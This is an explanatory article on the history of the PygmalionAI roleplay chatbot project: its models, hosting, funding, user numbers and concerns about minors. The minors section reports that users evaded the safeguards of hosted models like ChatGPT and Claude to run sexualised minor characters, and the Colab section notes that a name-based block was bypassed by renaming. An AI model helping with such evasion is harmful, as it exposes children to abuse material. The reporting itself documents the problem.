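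Users chatted with the model through a front end, while a back end ran it. TavernAI was only a front end, so users often paired it with a back end called KoboldAI. They started KoboldAI on Colab and pasted its web address into TavernAI, which then sent the persona and recent conversation to Google's machine and displayed the reply. Another program, text-generation-webui, did both jobs. *Helpful Links*, a mid-2023 directory for Pygmalion users, described it as a "simple CAI-like interface" (CAI is Character.AI).

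The KoboldAI Horde was a volunteer alternative to Colab, in which people lent their graphics cards to strangers. Agnaistic, a chat site that needed no registration, ran the 6B model on the Horde. Agnaistic's programmers had started from galatea-ui, an early interface by the Pygmalion developers, which they credit in their documentation. By July 2023 PygmalionAI was recommending the site as the easiest way to use its models and promising that chats would "remain anonymous". But a volunteer's computer still had to process the text, so users had to trust that volunteer not to read it.

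Running the model at home on a weaker graphics card was possible but slow. By Alpin's estimate, a 16GB card could generate up to 90 tokens in about five seconds, while a card that also had to use the computer's ordinary memory could take between 50 seconds and three minutes. Compressed versions, which store each parameter less precisely, later made this easier. By mid-2023 people could run Pygmalion without a graphics card, using 4 to 8GB of ordinary memory.

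### Google's block on Colab

In 2023, probably between March and the end of the summer, Google stopped Colab from running code that contained the name "PygmalionAI". The developers announced the block in an undated notice on PygmalionAI's *gradio-ui*, their first simple chat interface. Alpin was still recommending all four notebooks on 5 March, and *Helpful Links* described the block in a version that included the 13B model of May 2023 but none of the models released that September.

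The block was easy to get around because it matched a name. Users switched to copies of the models under other names, and other language models continued to work.

Google does not seem to have explained the decision publicly. Users attributed it to the models' heavy use of computing resources, which is plausible given Google's general policy. Google says in its Colab help pages that it gives priority to people who are actively programming, and that free users often lose their sessions when they bypass the notebook and generate content through a web interface. Pygmalion's users were doing that, but so were people running other chat models, so the policy doesn't explain why Google singled out Pygmalion. It may have been the most popular model of its kind on Colab. Google may also have objected to the sexual content, but there is no direct evidence of that.

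### The LLaMA models

In late February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers a family of language models called LLaMA, which somebody leaked in early March. *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* (Weiss and Sternlicht, 2024) describes the leak as a turning point for uncensored chatbots. One developer told Weiss and Sternlicht that the improvement over earlier open models was "huge".

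The Pygmalion developers moved to LLaMA within two months. 11b released a 7B model on 29 April, according to the commit history of PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-7b* (2023), and followed it on 18 May with PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-13b* (2023). Each had a companion model called Metharme that followed instructions better.

Meta's licence did not allow the project to republish LLaMA's weights, so 11b released XOR files instead. An XOR file records, bit by bit, where the fine-tuned model differs from Meta's original. A program can combine the file with Meta's weights to rebuild the fine-tuned model, but the file is useless without them. Some users evidently missed this, since TearGosling later edited the description of PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-7b* to emphasise that "you can't use these weights by themselves".

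The restriction made little difference in practice, because other people rebuilt the models and uploaded them whole, as in Neko-Institute-of-Science's *pygmalion-7b*. Runpod's *Pygmalion-7b from PygmalionAI has been released, and it's amazing* thanked "a kind soul" for another complete copy and told the company's customers, who rent graphics processors from it, how to download the model. The XOR files kept PygmalionAI from distributing Meta's weights itself and left any legal risk with the people who uploaded the complete versions.

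11b chose LLaMA even though he had objected to the licence on Meta's OPT models, and LLaMA's licence prevented him from publishing a model that worked by itself. He presumably thought LLaMA was good enough to justify the compromise. Runpod's reviewer preferred the new LLaMA-based models. Given a scene in which a detective arrives at the door, only the new models introduced a victim, which moved the story along. But the reviewer compared just three replies from each model to a single prompt, and Runpod had an interest in people renting hardware to run the models.

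### Pygmalion 2, Mythalion and Pygmalion 3

Meta allowed commercial use of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, and the project could publish complete weights again. In September 2023 PygmalionAI released Pygmalion 2 in 7B and 13B sizes. The dataset had 432 million tokens, perhaps thirty times as much text as the 56MB used to train the first 6B model. Almost a quarter came from roleplay forums, and up to 400,000 examples were answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4. The developers used only the Character.AI logs that people had submitted before the 6B release, hoping to recover some of that model's "soul".

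The team had used a single graphics card for the 1.3B model, but for the new 13B model it used eight H100s, lent by a donor at a time when these processors were in high demand.

The team released Mythalion at the same time. They made it by merging Pygmalion 2 with MythoMax, a popular roleplay model by a developer called Gryphe. Merging combines the parameters of two models in chosen proportions, with no further training. PygmalionAI's *Mythalion 13B* reports that the team's testers found the merged model better than MythoMax for roleplay, but the team published no scores.

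Pygmalion 3 took at least another ten months. The description of PygmalionAI's *Pygmalion-3-12B* is undated, but the team built the model on a version of Mistral's Nemo labelled July 2024. They blamed the wait on "delays, technical issues and us banging our heads against the wall". They released the model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which they presented as keeping a promise to their earliest supporters. The training was more modest than for Pygmalion 2. They used eight A40 GPUs and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

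### The website and the company

The developers had long promised a chat site of their own. They nicknamed it Galatea, the usual name for the statue in the Pygmalion myth, but users just called it "The Website". In mid-2023 *Helpful Links* asked people to be patient while the unpaid developers found the hardware. By September "Two more weeks" was the running joke whenever somebody asked for the launch date, and PygmalionAI repeated it in its own announcement. Tav, who managed the project, had by then studied more than 15 competing sites.

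The site eventually opened. Its homepage, which has a 2025 copyright notice, offers hosted models, a library of characters and paid subscriptions. The team writes in the FAQ that "our company focuses on building fun models and applications", and still describes PygmalionAI as an open-source project in the footer. It can be both, since a company can give away its models and charge people to use hosted versions.

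The company's ownership is less clear. In September 2023 the project named its core team as Alpin, TearGosling and Tav. AI Tools Directory's *PygmalionAI*, a promotional listing, calls the company PygmalionAI Inc. and mentions three co-founders, who could be the same three people, but it does not name them. It also says the project was originally the work of two people, again unnamed. The listing is a poor source for either claim.

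The project has received money and computing power from several sources. SpicyChat, a commercial roleplay site, paid for some of its operations and training in 2023. Arc Compute provided A40 GPUs for the smaller Pygmalion 2 model, and Hive Digital Technologies supplied the computing power for Pygmalion 3. The website also earns money from subscriptions, which cost $9.99 and $19.99 according to the directory Find AI List. AI Tools Directory calls the company "bootstrapped", meaning that it grew without outside investors. That could be true even with these sponsors, if none of them took a stake.

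It is uncertain whether the team is still working in late 2026. OpenRouter's *Pygmalion*, a page on a marketplace for AI models, still offered one Pygmalion model around October 2026, but other companies can host an open model long after its developers have stopped. The latest date on the project's own pages is 2025, in a copyright notice, and the promise of more models "on the way soon" came with Pygmalion 3.

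### How many people used it

The best early measure of the project's audience is the number of views of its guide. By their last edit, on 5 July 2023, the developers had thanked readers for more than 200,000 views, and the counter later reached 293,014. This suggests an audience well beyond the two 4chan threads, but the counter doesn't show how many views came from repeat visitors or how many readers went on to use a model.

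Hugging Face's figures are much smaller. In early 2025, about two years after its first upload, the 6B model had 744 likes, and PygmalionAI had 378 followers there. People need an account to like a model, and those who chatted through Agnaistic had little reason to open one. Downloads are also hard to interpret. Hugging Face showed 1,820 for the smaller Pygmalion 2 model sometime after December 2023, and a later page for Pygmalion 3 showed 168 in a month. One download can supply a site with thousands of users, and the counts exclude people who used a renamed or compressed copy from elsewhere.

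In 2025, PygmalionAI advertised that its website had more than 101,200 users, about 3,950 characters and 35,000 "open chats". If each open chat belonged to a different user, roughly two-thirds of the accounts had none. The user total is therefore probably closer to the number of people who ever signed up than to the number of regular users. ToolMage's *PygmalionAI Alternatives*, an undated directory page, estimates 156,300 visits a month and a recent fall of about a quarter, but gives no method. Character.AI was already getting hundreds of times as many visits in early 2023.

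### Minors and uncensored models

PygmalionAI warned that the 6B model was unsuitable for minors but could not enforce this, because a downloaded model cannot check a user's age. In later warnings for the 7B model, Mythalion and Pygmalion 3, the developers wrote that the model "was not fine-tuned to be safe and harmless" and had learned from lewd text, but they did not mention minors.

The best evidence of abusive uses comes from other services. On Chub AI, a site for sharing and chatting with characters, Weiss and Sternlicht found more than 500 scenarios involving sexual roleplay with children. Its founder, who goes by Lore, told them he had built it because of Character.AI's restrictions and did not moderate the written scenarios. *Character Flaws*, a study of five platforms by Graphika, a company that analyses online communities, identified more than 10,000 characters presented as sexualised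 minors in early 2025. Nearly all were on Chub AI, and just over 100 were on the other four platforms, which included SpicyChat and Character.AI.

Neither investigation examined PygmalionAI's models or its website, but there are indirect connections. SpicyChat sponsored Pygmalion 2. *Helpful Links* pointed Pygmalion's users to Chub's character library, and *Shrimple guide into JanitorAI/Chub Venus & KoboldAI*, an undated user guide, recommended the 6B model for chatting on Chub and a similar site, JanitorAI. Some people therefore almost certainly used Pygmalion with characters from these sites, but there is no evidence of how many did or which characters they chose.

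This kind of roleplay was also possible without open models. Graphika found that some of the characters came with notes advertising that they worked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose safeguards users had learned to evade. This weakens the argument that keeping model weights private would prevent abuse. But a company that hosts its own model can still ban users or tighten its safeguards, whereas nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

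Experts also disagreed about how much harm text-only roleplay of this kind does. Jacob Appel, a psychiatric ethicist, told Weiss and Sternlicht that it might protect real children by giving some people an alternative, but he thought it was too early for firm conclusions. Paul Bleakley, a criminologist who studies online abuse, thought it could make real abuse more likely by "lowering the bar of access".

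The case for uncensored models rests mostly on adults whose roleplay has nothing to do with children. In 404 Media's *DIY Chatbots Unleash Large Language Models’ Repressed Sexuality*, people who made characters described exploring desires they would have been embarrassed to raise with a partner. One argued that only a model on the user's own machine was really private, because somebody might always be reading chats on a hosted service. That is a strong argument for local models, but in early 2023 Pygmalion users without a powerful graphics card were sending their chats through Google's computers or a Horde volunteer's.

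PygmalionAI has more responsibility when it runs its own website than it had when it only published files, because on the site it can check users' ages and remove characters. The company advertises access to characters "without any restrictions", so it is unclear what, if anything, it forbids.

Character.AI became stricter over the same period. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025). Until then it would limit them to two hours a day, then less, and it was introducing age verification. The company cited questions from regulators. It also faced several lawsuits, including one connected to a teenager's suicide and another alleging that a chatbot had encouraged a child to self-harm. The filter that Pygmalion's founders had resented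 mainly targeted sexual content, so it was poorly suited to preventing harms like these.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step". But she asked how the company would verify ages without invading users' privacy, and whether it had considered the effect of suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on its characters. She also pointed out that the features that encourage dependence affect adults too.
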